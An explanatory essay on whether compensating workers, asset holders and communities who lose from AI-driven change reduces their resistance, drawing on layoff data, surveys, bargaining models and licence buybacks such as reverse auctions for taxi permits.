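# Compensating the losers of rapid AI-driven change, and whether it reduces resistance

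## The losses AI can cause and the ways people resist

AI systems now write software, answer customers' complaints and drive taxis, work that only people did until recently. Such a change can make a society richer overall and still leave some people, firms and towns worse off. Economists call them the losers from the change, a term not meant as a judgement. Compensation is money, assets, guarantees or services that losers receive because of their loss. One argument for it is fairness. The other is that it may persuade losers to let the change go ahead. Those who get nothing have reason to resist, meaning to act to stop, delay or punish the change. Governments and employers have acted on this second argument many times. They have bought out fishing crews, funded coal regions after the mines shut, and guaranteed dockworkers' pay in return for accepting new machinery. How far these payments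 reduced resistance, and how far the findings apply to AI, are empirical questions.

### Four kinds of loss

The most familiar loss is of earnings, when a worker loses a job or keeps it at lower pay. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs finds workers aged 35 and over are hurt most by AI layoffs, with job searches about five weeks longer. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports a claim by a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta that the robotaxis of Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, are pushing down its members' pay. The union has an obvious interest in making this claim.

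A second group loses because something they own falls in value. A New York taxi medallion, the permit that a yellow cab needs, is valuable because the city limits the number of cabs. Cheap driverless rides would make medallions less valuable, and their owners would lose wealth even if they had never driven a cab.

AI can also harm local economies. If a town's main employer is a call centre and software takes over the calls, the café across the road loses its lunch trade, house prices fall and the council collects less tax. Most of the people who bear these losses never worked in the call centre, so they get no severance pay.

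AI can also cause status loss, the loss of standing, purpose or community that came with a job. An illustrator who moves from drawing to correcting a model's drawings may keep the same salary and still feel demoted. In the essay *AI & Jobs*, Leicht argues that cash transfers do little for people's standing or sense of meaning.

The same person can suffer all four losses, but some are easier to value than others. A taxi medallion has a market price, and lost wages can be estimated reasonably well. A town's decline has no single claimant for a government to compensate, and it is unclear how much to pay someone for lost standing.

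### Changes made by markets and changes made by the state

Many of these losses result from employers' own decisions rather than from legislation. UNITE HERE Local 34, a union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University, complains of "passive automation". According to the union's report, as described by Deminne (2026) in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*, the workforce is shrinking as the university brings in AI, without mass layoffs. American workers in this position usually have few claims beyond their contract, and the case for public money has to rest on need, on the idea that those who gain from a change should share with those who lose from it, or on prudence.

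Other losses follow from government decisions. Driverless taxis generally need permission to operate, so taxi drivers who lose work can point to the government's decision to grant it. Restrictions on AI create losers as well. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, mention a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. If Congress passed it, the bill would hurt electricians, chip makers and landowners who had counted on the building boom.

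When a state decision causes the loss, responsibility is easier to assign and the claim to payment is stronger, especially where people relied on the state's own earlier rules. A city that sells taxi medallions and later licenses a fleet that doesn't need them has lowered the value of what it sold. A reasonable objection is that governments change rules constantly, that anyone who buys a licence takes that risk, and that a state could hardly legislate if it had to pay for every loss it caused. It is also hard to separate losses caused by the state from those caused by companies, since a robotaxi needs both a permit and a company willing to run it, and declining to regulate AI is also a state decision. The distinction still matters for resistance, because people who lose from a state decision can try to block a vote or pressure an official.

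### Forms of resistance

Massachusetts drivers have resisted driverless ride-hailing. The governor's office had planned to legalise it through a clause in an economic development bill, but dropped the clause after the state's economic development secretary met labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the *Boston Globe*). Opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions has kept Waymo out of New York City, though the company operates in ten other American cities (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*).

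Lobbying of this kind is one of the milder forms of resistance, and voting is the mildest. On 3 November 2026, data centres featured in 41 ballot measures across ten American states, and in all but one of them voters backed restrictions or bans. Ohio alone had 21 measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five banned all data centres. But the worries listed in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) are about water, electricity, land, noise and the strain on local grids. In *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, Cameron sees fear for jobs as part of the wider opposition to AI. That is plausible, but compensating laid-off clerks would not address local complaints such as noise from cooling systems.

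Stronger forms of resistance include lawsuits, followed by strikes and other pressure at work. In May 2026, members of the New York Times Guild, the newspaper's union, rallied outside the newspaper's offices (Smith, 2026, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*). AI was one of several grievances, as they wanted stronger protections against it along with affordable health care, hybrid working and higher pay. Losers can also refuse to comply. For example, staff might ignore new software, or a company told to stop training large models might continue in secret. Some losers may go further and turn to sabotage.

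The most extreme resistance is violent. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a *Wall Street Journal* report by Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), says officers found a manifesto that called for the killing of AI executives and investors. It also describes a surge of threats against AI companies. Job loss does not explain all of this hostility. Some people oppose AI without having lost anything to it yet, and it is hard to see what payment would end their opposition.

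A government that meets resistance can give way, as Massachusetts did, compensate those who lose from the change, or use coercive enforcement, which means imposing the change through fines, seizure, police or troops. Most policies mix these, for instance by offering money until a deadline and fining people after it.

### Where things stand in late 2026

So far, people have resisted AI much more than the measured job losses would suggest. US unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0%, though Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that economists think it fell for the wrong reason: about 178,000 people left the labour force that month, while employers cut a net 6,000 jobs.

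Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in an economy that employs well over 100 million people. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the count includes only announced cuts for which the company named AI as the reason. It therefore omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, the pattern the Yale union describes. As of June, Goldman estimated from its modelling that the net drag from AI was about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. The bank sees the damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and laid-off graphic designers are unlikely to get them.

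The count may also be too high, since a chief executive who wants to cut staff anyway can use AI as a flattering excuse. Cameron quotes one labour researcher who suspects this. The monthly numbers also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. Goldman's economists say that no wave of AI layoffs has arrived. They expect displacement to grow after 2027 and warn that the full effect may not show until a recession, because in past recessions routine jobs disappeared quickly and did not come back.

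### What politicians and the public ask for

If people who lose from AI were already demanding compensation, their demands would probably come up in parliament. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, dated between January 2023 and April 2026, and searched them for AI-related words in many languages. They then used a language model to classify the 19,411 speeches this search found, without giving it the speaker's party. The model identified 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work, and recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response the speaker wanted. As a check, a human coder independently classified 538 speeches. The coder's classifications matched the model's 97.8% of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. Agreement on the proposed responses was lower but still good.

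Compensation made up 2.3% of all the responses mentioned, compared with 55.2% for promoting and investing in AI, 21.8% for regulation and restriction, and 20.6% for training. The compensation category includes basic income and shorter working hours for everyone, which need not depend on any loss. Retraining for displaced workers, which is a service to losers, is counted under training instead. Reskilling employees accounts for 45.6% of the training category. Even if all of that counted as compensation, the share would be roughly 12%.

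About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view of AI described it as a threat to work, whereas 80 to 86% of such speeches by liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right speakers described it as an opportunity. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research linked exposure to automation with votes for those parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that there may not yet be enough identifiable AI losers to organise politics around compensation, which fits the layoff figures, and that visible displacement could change this. However, speeches may not reflect how parties legislate, and the party differences are associations, so they cannot show that ideology causes the positions.

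Surveys give a rough idea of what the public wants. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between paired invented regulatory proposals, which varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. They also preferred safety when the questions concerned AI in the workplace, but there they had no clear preference between government and company control. Support for regulating AI did not vary significantly by occupation, which suggests that it extends beyond the most exposed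 workers.

None of the survey's proposals offered anyone money, so the survey cannot show whether people would accept faster change in exchange for payment. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts existing proposals for helping workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts".

### How to tell whether a payment worked

Compensation often goes where resistance is already fiercest, so comparing places that received it with places that didn't can make it seem to increase unrest. Suppose a government licenses driverless taxis across the country. It pays drivers in ten cities where they are blockading the streets ten times a month, and pays nothing in ten cities with two blockades a month. A year later, the paid cities have six blockades a month and the unpaid cities still have two. Comparing only the later figures would suggest that compensation triples unrest, even though blockades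 fell in the paid cities and the gap was wider before anyone was paid.

Looking only at the paid cities is no better. Blockades there fell by four a month, but some of that drop would have happened anyway as protesters got tired and went back to work. The analyst needs a comparison group of cities that also began with ten blockades a month but received no money. If blockades in those cities fell to seven, then three of the four would have stopped without payment, and the analyst can attribute only one to the payment.

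Comparing paid and unpaid cities also misleads if officials skipped places where they knew the drivers were about to settle. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, in which a rule or accident determines whether similar people are paid, for reasons unrelated to how hard they would fight. A lottery, a county line, or a cut-off date can create one, for example if drivers licensed in June qualify and drivers licensed in July do not. Even then, unpaid drivers may grow angrier when they hear that others were paid, which makes the payment look more effective than it was. Researchers must also check that the change went ahead, because resistance to driverless taxis dies down when a governor withdraws the permit, too.

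Where no such accident exists, researchers can create the comparison with a survey experiment. They randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a policy, say one with a payment to displaced drivers and one without, and compare the answers. Random assignment means the two groups should be alike in everything else. Lundgren and Tallberg used the same logic for their regulatory proposals. The weakness is that these experiments measure only stated opinions. A driver who tells a pollster that a payment would be fair has not yet received one or given up his licence, and may still join a blockade.

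## When a payment can buy acceptance

Economists often judge a change by asking whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. They call this the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who each proposed a version in 1939. Suppose a company wants a city's permission to run driverless taxis. For every driver it displaces, the company would gain $150,000 over the years and the driver would lose $100,000 in earnings. The change passes the test because the company could pay each driver $100,000 and keep the other $50,000.

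The test does not require the company to pay anything, though. A driver who gets nothing is $100,000 poorer and has the same reason to fight the permit, whether or not the company could have afforded to help. *Worker retraining and transfer payments* (Jain, 2017) points out that a reform which could leave everyone better off does so only if some redistribution actually happens. The test can help a government decide whether a change is worth making, but predicting who will resist it requires looking at what the losers expect to gain by fighting.

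### The bargain between winners and losers

A driver who accepts the change loses L, here $100,000, and receives a payment T. A driver who resists spends c on the fight, in lost working days, legal fees and fines, and has a chance p of stopping the change. If resistance fails the driver still loses L, so fighting costs (1 − p)L + c on average. Accepting costs L − T. Accepting is at least as good as fighting when

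T ≥ pL − c

The right-hand side is the acceptance price, the smallest payment for which a given loser will stop resisting.

The company can do a similar calculation. It gains G if the change goes ahead. A fight would cause damage D, through delays, lawyers' bills and smashed cars, and carry a chance p that the company never gets G. The company ends up with G − T if it settles and (1 − p)G − D on average if it fights, so it will pay up to pG + D to settle.

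Suppose the drivers have a 30% chance of blocking the permit, and a fight would cost each driver $5,000 and the company $10,000 per driver. Each driver's acceptance price is 0.3 × $100,000 − $5,000, or $25,000. The company will pay up to 0.3 × $150,000 + $10,000, or $55,000 per driver. Any sum between $25,000 and $55,000 leaves both sides better off than a fight, and where they settle depends largely on which side is better able to wait.

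A driver who settles for $25,000 is still $75,000 worse off than before the robotaxis came. The company would agree to full compensation of $100,000 only if the drivers had at least a 60% chance of winning. So the payment that ends resistance can be much smaller than a fair one.

A settlement also doesn't show that the change was worth making. If the company gained only $60,000 per driver, the change would fail the Kaldor-Hicks test by $40,000. But the company would still pay up to $28,000 to avoid a fight and the drivers would accept $25,000, so the robotaxis would be introduced anyway.

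The calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If the drivers think they have a 60% chance of winning but the company thinks they have a 10% chance, the drivers will want at least $55,000 and the company will offer at most $25,000. They will then have a fight that both could have avoided. The calculation also treats resistance only as a cost. Some people would pay to hurt a company that had insulted them, so they would want more to accept than this calculation gives.

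### Why organised losers get more

Two people can suffer the same loss and have very different acceptance prices. Suppose drivers would lose $100,000 each, but their union has a 60% chance of blocking the permit and can spread the cost of the fight so that each member pays only $2,000. Each member's acceptance price is $58,000. Now suppose freelance illustrators would also lose $100,000 each, but they have a 3% chance of stopping the change and would each have to spend $5,000 trying. Their acceptance price is minus $2,000. They will not fight even without compensation, so a company that pays only to avoid trouble will offer them nothing.

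The illustrators' weakness is partly a problem of free riding. If a thousand of them campaigned together, they might have a 30% chance of success, but each one who joins adds perhaps 0.03 percentage points to that chance. That is worth $30 to someone with $100,000 at stake, so each would rather let the others campaign. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, describe this as a standard explanation for why governments fail to adopt efficient policies, since the people who benefit from the existing arrangement are often few and well organised, while the many who would gain from changing it are scattered. With AI, the losers may well be the scattered group. The Massachusetts drivers had a union and a bill they could get the governor's office to amend, whereas clerks whose jobs disappear as colleagues retire have no permit to contest and often no colleagues left to organise.

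### Voting without knowing who will gain

Uncertainty about who will gain can also stop a reform, even when everyone has equal political power. Fernandez and Rodrik showed that a majority can vote down a reform that would benefit a majority, simply because people do not know in advance whether they will be among the winners.

In their example, 40% of people work in a sector that the reform would expand and 60% in a sector that it would shrink. After the reform, a third of the workers in the shrinking sector move to the growing one and gain, as does everyone already there. The rest lose. If there were 100 voters and each gained or lost $20,000, the 60 winners would gain a total of $1.2 million and the 40 losers would lose a total of $800,000. The reform would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, and a majority would benefit.

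But before the vote, the 60 workers in the shrinking sector do not know which 20 of them will gain. Each has a one in three chance of gaining $20,000 and a two in three chance of losing $20,000, an average loss of about $6,700. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails. This can happen even if they are all rational, unafraid of risk, and aware that 60 people would gain.

Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that leaves most people worse off. In another of their examples, 70% of people end up losing a little and 30% gain a lot, and the reform wins the vote because each uncertain voter expects a small gain on average. Over time, though, uncertainty favours keeping things as they are. Once a reform is in place, people find out how they have fared, and a disappointed majority can repeal it. If voters reject a reform, they never find out who would have gained, so they go on rejecting it.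 Voters who expect a repeal may also vote against a reform from the outset, because changing jobs is not worth the cost if the reform will not last.

Fernandez and Rodrik thought this could explain the history of trade reform in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments there opened up trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policy. These cases are weak evidence, because they were chosen for reforms that lasted and business may have changed its position for other reasons. Ciccone, in a comment also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), used the same model to argue that reforms may be more durable than Fernandez and Rodrik suggest, because people move into the activities a reform favours and then vote to keep it. They do so even if they would have rejected the reform had they known their own prospects from the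 start.

AI creates this kind of uncertainty on a large scale. An accountant can see that AI will change accountancy, but not whether it will make her more productive or make her redundant. Guaranteed compensation would work like insurance for people like her. In the example with 100 voters, paying each of the 40 losers $15,000, funded by a $10,000 tax on each of the 60 winners, reduces the uncertain workers' average loss to zero. A slightly more generous payment should win their votes.

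After the reform, the 60 winners know who they are, and because they are a majority, they can vote to abolish the tax. Fernandez and Rodrik briefly note at the end of their paper that a majority that benefits from the reform has an incentive to go back on the deal. If the uncertain workers foresee this, they will vote against the reform despite the promise.

### Elites who would lose power

The problem is harder still when people stand to lose power. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why some countries adopted railways quickly in the nineteenth century while others lagged far behind, although everyone could see how useful they were. They argue that the groups that block a technology are usually those that fear losing political power because of it, since people who would lose only income often lack the means to stop it. A ruling class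 can allow railways and tax the proceeds only if it expects to stay in power. If the railways are likely to bring it down, it could accept a pension in return for stepping aside, but it would then have no power to make its successors keep paying.

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), Acemoglu and Robinson work out when elites will block new technology. An elite facing strong political competition is unlikely to, because holding back growth would give its rivals a chance to take power. A very secure elite is also unlikely to, because the technology poses little danger to it. Blocking is most likely when competition is limited but the elite's position is under threat. The risk rises with the value of holding power and may fall if there is a foreign threat, because a backward country is easier to defeat. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Britain, Germany and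 the United States industrialised during the nineteenth century while the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary blocked development. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, since the countries differed in many other ways.

Something similar may happen on a smaller scale. A payment to taxi drivers does not compensate the leaders of a taxi association for losing most of their members and the influence at city hall that came with them, so the leaders may reject an offer that the drivers would have taken.

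### How doubt raises the price

Most compensation arrives after the loss, so at the time when losers decide whether to fight, it is only a promise. Suppose they think it has a probability q of being honoured. A promise of T is then worth qT to them on average, and the promised sum must be at least

(pL − c)/q

The taxi drivers' acceptance price is $25,000, so the company must promise $31,250 if they are 80% confident of getting the money, and $50,000 if they are 50% confident. At 40% it would have to promise $62,500, but a company that intended to pay would spend at most $55,000. In this example, such a company cannot promise enough once confidence falls below about 45%. Promising more may not help, because the company saves more by breaking a larger promise. By the time the drivers find out that it has broken its promise, the robotaxis are on the streets and the drivers have much less chance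 of stopping them.

Jain and Mukand developed this point for governments in a 2003 paper. As Jain describes it, a government's preferred policy changes over time because it wants to win the next election, and voters know this. When most people gain from a reform, the government that has to pay compensation will answer to the winners. By the same reasoning, a promise to a losing majority is easier to believe, because the losers can vote to continue the payments. A minority has less power to do this, so if AI makes most people somewhat better off and a tenth of workers much worse off, that tenth has good reason to worry about payments that depend on a yearly vote.

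Doubt about future compensation can even turn people against a reform that is going well. *Walk the Line* (Jain, Majumdar and Mukand, 2014) models a reform that proceeds in stages and gradually reveals the winners. As the number of winners grows, the remaining workers see that they may soon lose control of the government, and with it their chance of compensation. They may then block the next stage even if it would raise average income. The paper compares Argentina and Uruguay, which both began vigorous reforms around 1989. Average wages rose slightly more in Uruguay, by 7.7% against 6.8%, but Argentina's government was more committed to redistribution. The wage gap between medium- and low-skilled workers narrowed by 7% in Argentina and widened by 7.2% in Uruguay. Argentina's president easily won re-election in 1995, while Uruguay's government lost power the same year after widespread protests.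 The contrast fits the theory, but two countries are too few to show how much of it was due to belief in compensation.

Losers may also doubt that the money will go to the right people. *State capacity, redistributive compensation and the political economy of economic policy reform* (Jain and Majumdar, 2016) examines states that have trouble identifying and taxing the winners. If voters cannot see who won and who lost, they have reason to suspect that the government will call its supporters losers and pay them.

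### Paying in stages

A government that cannot afford to satisfy everyone at once may be tempted to proceed gradually. *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition to a Market Economy* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1991) models a reforming government in Eastern Europe that needs workers to approve mass layoffs. Some workers have good prospects elsewhere and would accept a small payment to leave, but the government cannot tell which ones.

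If half of 100 workers would leave for $10,000 and the other half only for $40,000, a single offer that everyone accepts costs $4 million, because those who would have left for $10,000 also get $40,000. An offer of $10,000 costs $500,000 and still shrinks the workforce by half. Dewatripont and Roland found that when exit payments are expensive enough to make partial reform preferable, and the government cannot commit itself to future offers, its best option is to reform gradually. But workers who expect a better offer next year may turn down this year's.

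They also found that a government that controls what comes to a vote can win majority approval for plans that hurt the majority in the long run by threatening to assemble a different majority next time. If workers refuse a poor offer today, the government may later make a deal with everyone else at their expense. This threat makes layoffs cheaper for the government, but it seems a bad way to build trust. Workers who remember it will probably want more money or firmer guarantees before they agree to anything else.

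### Making a promise credible

Paying up front is the simplest solution. If the drivers already have the money, their doubts about the future no longer matter and $25,000 is enough. But the winners may not have the cash before the gains arrive, and may be unable to borrow it. The drivers could also take the money and keep fighting, so the company needs some assurance too.

An escrow account deals with both worries. The company pays the money to an independent trustee, who releases it to the drivers when the first robotaxi carries a paying passenger and returns it if the city refuses the permit. The company therefore can't launch the service and keep the money, and the drivers get nothing by blocking it. The main drawback is that neither side can use the money in the meantime. The parties also need a release condition that is easy to verify, since one such as "when the service is running successfully"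 would invite another dispute.

A contract is cheaper because nobody has to set money aside, and a court can enforce it. But the payments still depend on the company's finances, and a start-up that promises ten years of payments may not exist in ten years. Promises can also buy votes directly. *Democratic Policy Decisions with Decentralized Promises Contingent on Vote Outcome* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2023) models a committee whose members promise each other payments that fall due only if a reform passes. Members who care a lot about the reform pay those who care less, which stops opponents from luring away the least enthusiastic supporters. The reform passes, but some of the money may go to lukewarm supporters instead of the people the reform hurts most. The model also assumes that members keep their promises after the vote.

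Governments can also make compensation a legal right that each loser can claim in court. This protects people against officials who want to spend the money elsewhere, but much less against a new legislature. Trade adjustment assistance, the American programme for workers displaced by imports, ended when Congress let it expire, and Canada cancelled its carbon rebate when it dropped the consumer carbon charge. A right to payments that have already begun, or a lump sum paid before the next election, is harder to take back.

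### What people in fossil-fuel regions believe

The best survey evidence on whether losers believe such promises comes from American coal, oil and gas regions, where people have long experienced industrial decline and politicians' offers of help. In *Asking People, Communities, and Companies*, a chapter of their book *Uncertain Futures*, Gazmararian and Tingley (2023) asked respondents to imagine that the federal government had promised a ten-year investment in their area. Respondents then said whether they expected the government to reduce, maintain or expand the investment, and how sure they were. In a national sample of 3,018 people, 71% either thought that the government would cut the investment or were unsure that it would continue. Local officials and visitors to county fairs in the coal and gas country of south-west Pennsylvania were more pessimistic than the public. Gazmararian set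 up a booth at the fairs to reach people who rarely answer surveys.

Other questions produced similar answers. Only 17% of a national sample thought the federal government would keep a promise to send states and localities money to deal with climate change. Asked about past economic policies affecting their area, 11% said the government had always kept its promises, 50% said sometimes and 38% said rarely. In another survey, about 70% expected displaced workers to get little or no government help, whether the jobs were lost to government policy or to new technology. An official in rural Illinois told the researchers that "local folks don't count on anything until it's in hand."

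These figures are not estimates of q. The 71% combines people who expect a cut with people who are merely unsure, and a respondent who says the government sometimes keeps its promises might put the odds in a particular case anywhere from 20% to 80%. The questions were also about the federal government in general, while a Democrat was president, and Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats. Trust in the government was the strongest predictor of whether people believed the climate promise, ahead of party. Even so, many people in these regions seem likely to heavily discount a promise of money in ten years.

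Many of them would still like to have the money. In an earlier survey of 248 people at county fairs in the same part of Appalachia, 66% said they would be likely to support a policy to move away from fossil fuels if it included help for fossil-fuel workers and communities (Gazmararian 2023, *Fossil Fuel Communities Support Climate Policy Coupled with Just Transition Assistance*). In a national sample, the figure was 83%. Everyone at the fairs heard the version with help included, so we can't tell how many would have supported the policy without it. Gazmararian did compare the two versions nationally. Mentioning assistance raised support, by about 11% among Republicans. But most people in the national sample had no job or town at stake, so their answers are weak evidence about what losers would accept.

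The fair-goers also chose repeatedly between pairs of assistance packages with randomly varied features. Funding for workers' pensions or health care made them about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a package. Vouchers for moving costs appealed to the national sample but not to the people who would have had to move. The fair-goers preferred retraining that lasted about a year, while the national sample leaned towards shorter courses. A government that designs compensation by asking taxpayers what seems reasonable could easily spend money on things the losers do not want.

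More than half of the fair-goers thought that coal was still competitive. Gazmararian told a random half of the sample that a move away from coal might be inevitable because of cheap natural gas and renewables, and this group was about 11 percentage points more likely to support packages that offered retraining for clean-energy jobs. If coal is declining anyway, people have less to gain by blocking climate policy, so under the bargaining formula their acceptance price should fall. But the experiment did not measure that price directly, and people may well react differently when a company that stands to gain tells them the change is inevitable.

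According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Unlocking Climate Impasse*, Gazmararian and Tingley see the lack of credible promises as the most important barrier to the energy transition. Their surveys show that doubt about such promises is widespread, but not that removing it would end the opposition. *Can Credibility Overcome Elite Polarization?*, Hopkins and Sigler's 2024 review of Gazmararian and Tingley's book, asks whether better promises can do much when party leaders are so divided. If voters take their views on climate policy from politicians they trust, even money in escrow may not change many minds. In separate work, Gazmararian and Tingley found that governments can design assistance in ways that reduce people's doubts, so at least some of the scepticism seems to be about particular designs rather than government itself.

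### Whether compensation rewards threats and careless investment

A payment that ends one dispute may encourage others, because other groups will notice that the threat worked. The acceptance price also rises with p, so losers who expect a payment have a reason to become more threatening. If the taxi drivers can raise their chance of success from 30% to 50% by hiring better lawyers or blockading the airport, their acceptance price rises by $20,000 each. They may spend much of that on the threat itself, which is a waste from society's point of view.

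Expected compensation can also make people invest carelessly. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about government action is much like other business uncertainty, and that markets usually handle it more efficiently than government relief does. Suppose an investor can spend $1 million on a call centre that will return $1.3 million if the law stays as it is, and nothing if the government approves software that replaces it. If the chance of approval is 40%, the average return is $780,000, and the investor should put the money elsewhere. If the government guarantees a refund of the $1 million on approval, the average return rises to $1.18 million. The investor then builds the call centre, and taxpayers bear an expected cost of $400,000 for a project that loses money on average.

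Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, summarizes Kaplow as arguing that relief weakens people's incentive to anticipate desirable changes in the law, and that private insurance can cover the risk unless the market fails. Kaplow also built a formal model in which relief remains inefficient even when private insurance makes people less careful. The argument applies to exemptions for existing investments and gradual phase-ins as well as cash, since all of them shield people from some of the effects of their choices.

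The argument is strong for investors, who can spread their money across many companies, but much weaker for workers. A driver can't easily spread a working life across many occupations or buy insurance against losing the job to software. Someone who trained as an illustrator in 2005 could not reasonably have foreseen image generators, so compensating that person now does little to distort career choices, provided that people entering the trade today do not expect the same treatment.

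In other cases, the government itself encouraged the investment. In *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity*, Logue argues that when Congress uses a tax break to encourage an investment and later withdraws it, the efficient policy is to let existing investors keep it. If investors thought they might lose the break after spending the money, Congress would have to offer a larger one to get the same result. Shavell (2008) makes a related point about people who have already paid to comply with a rule. If a factory has just installed a filter required by law, replacing it with a better one brings only a small further improvement, so it may be best to let the factory keep the old one. Both arguments support protecting people who relied on the old rules, but not paying someone who bought a taxi medallion knowing that the city was about to license robotaxis.

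In Jain's model, compensation can defeat the reform it is meant to help. Workers in a shrinking sector can pay to retrain, which improves their chance of ending up among the winners. Compensation taxes winners and pays losers, so it makes retraining less worthwhile. In Jain's example, winners gain 500, losers lose 200, and retraining costs 120 and raises a worker's chance of winning from a quarter to a half. Without compensation, workers retrain, expect a net gain of 30 and vote for the reform. If winners are taxed 200 and losers receive 75, retraining is no longer worth its cost, so workers skip it, expect to lose about 19 and vote against the reform.

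The result depends on a very wasteful scheme, though. In the model, at least half the population gains from the reform, so the tax raises more than enough to give every loser 200, but each receives only 75. If all the money reached the losers, nobody would be worse off and the reform would pass. The example is a good argument against badly run compensation, and for helping with the cost of retraining, but it doesn't show that compensation in general loses votes.

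The most important reply to Kaplow is that the efficiency argument assumes the change will happen. If the taxi drivers have a 30% chance of stopping it, a city that refuses on principle to let anyone pay them $25,000 is risking a net gain of $50,000 per driver (the company's $150,000 gain less the driver's $100,000 loss) to improve the incentives of future investors. That may still be right if many other groups are watching, but it isn't obvious. In *Transition Policy* (2003), Kaplow extended the analysis to the government's own incentives. A government that has to pay for the losses it causes has a reason to count them before it acts, but it may also avoid changes that would be worth the money.

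Governments can limit the bad incentives by paying according to a rule. They can base the amount on the size of the loss, not on the trouble people cause, exclude anyone who entered the trade after a set date, and cover only part of the loss so that people still have some reason to plan ahead. This costs more than paying only those who cause trouble. Suppose 1,000 people will each lose $100,000, but only 100 are organised enough to fight, and each of those would accept $25,000 to drop their opposition. Settling with the 100 costs $2.5 million. Offering the same amount to all 1,000, including the 900 who would not have fought, costs $25 million.

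## Buying back licences, permits and property

A buyback is a payment for surrendering an asset, licence or permit that a change bans or devalues. These losses are the easiest to compensate because officials can count the items and most once had a market price. Australian governments have bought back handguns and fishing licences, as well as sunbeds after the state of Victoria outlawed commercial solariums. Victoria's taxi industry cited all of these buybacks when it asked for better terms, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the Commercial Passenger Vehicle Industry Act 2017 reforms* (2019).

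Officials first have to define what people must hand in. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in 2019, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. But owners could easily convert some legal guns into banned ones with spare parts, as the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* explains, so the boundary between legal and banned guns was never clear. Officials then find the holders, which is simple if the state issued every permit and kept a list. Next they set a price and pay it, ideally when the item changes hands. Finally they enforce a deadline, after which the licence is void or keeping the item is an offence. Without a deadline, holders who think the price might rise have a reason to wait.

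### Three ways to set the price

The quickest method is a fixed schedule, a published list of what the government will pay for each type of item. New Zealand used one to buy back guns. Owners of rare or heavily modified guns could pay NZ$138 for an individual valuation by a panel of experts, and anyone who disagreed with an assessor could appeal, ultimately to a judge. The main drawback of a schedule is that the government has to guess what holders will accept.

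Negotiation works best with a few holders, or with an organisation that can speak for all of them. The price depends on bargaining strength, as in the acceptance-price formula, and talks can take years. A holder whose agreement is essential can demand far more than the item is worth, which is one reason states keep the power of compulsory purchase.

The third method is a reverse auction, in which holders compete to sell at the lowest price. Suppose a city wants to retire three of its five taxi permits. Ann would sell hers for $40,000, Ben for $60,000, Carla for $90,000, Dev for $120,000 and Eve for $200,000, but the city doesn't know these figures. It offers everyone $250,000 and gradually lowers the price. Holders can drop out at any point and keep their permits. Eve leaves when the price falls below $200,000, and Dev leaves below $120,000. Only three sellers remain, so the auction stops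 and the city pays Ann, Ben and Carla about $120,000 each, or $360,000 in total. With a fixed schedule, it might have guessed $80,000 and got only two permits, or guessed $150,000 and paid $600,000 for four.

Bluffing doesn't help a holder with one permit. If Carla dropped out at $130,000 to push the price up, the auction would stop there with Ann, Ben and Dev as the sellers. She would keep a permit worth $90,000 to her when she could have sold it for $120,000.

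A firm that owns several permits can do better by withholding one. If one firm owned both Ben's and Carla's permits and kept Carla's out of the auction, the price would stop at $200,000, when Eve left. The firm would have $200,000 and a permit worth $90,000, compared with $240,000 from selling both, and the city's bill would rise to $600,000. A reverse auction is also a poor choice when the state needs every item. If the city had to retire all five permits, Eve could hold out for as much as the city could pay.

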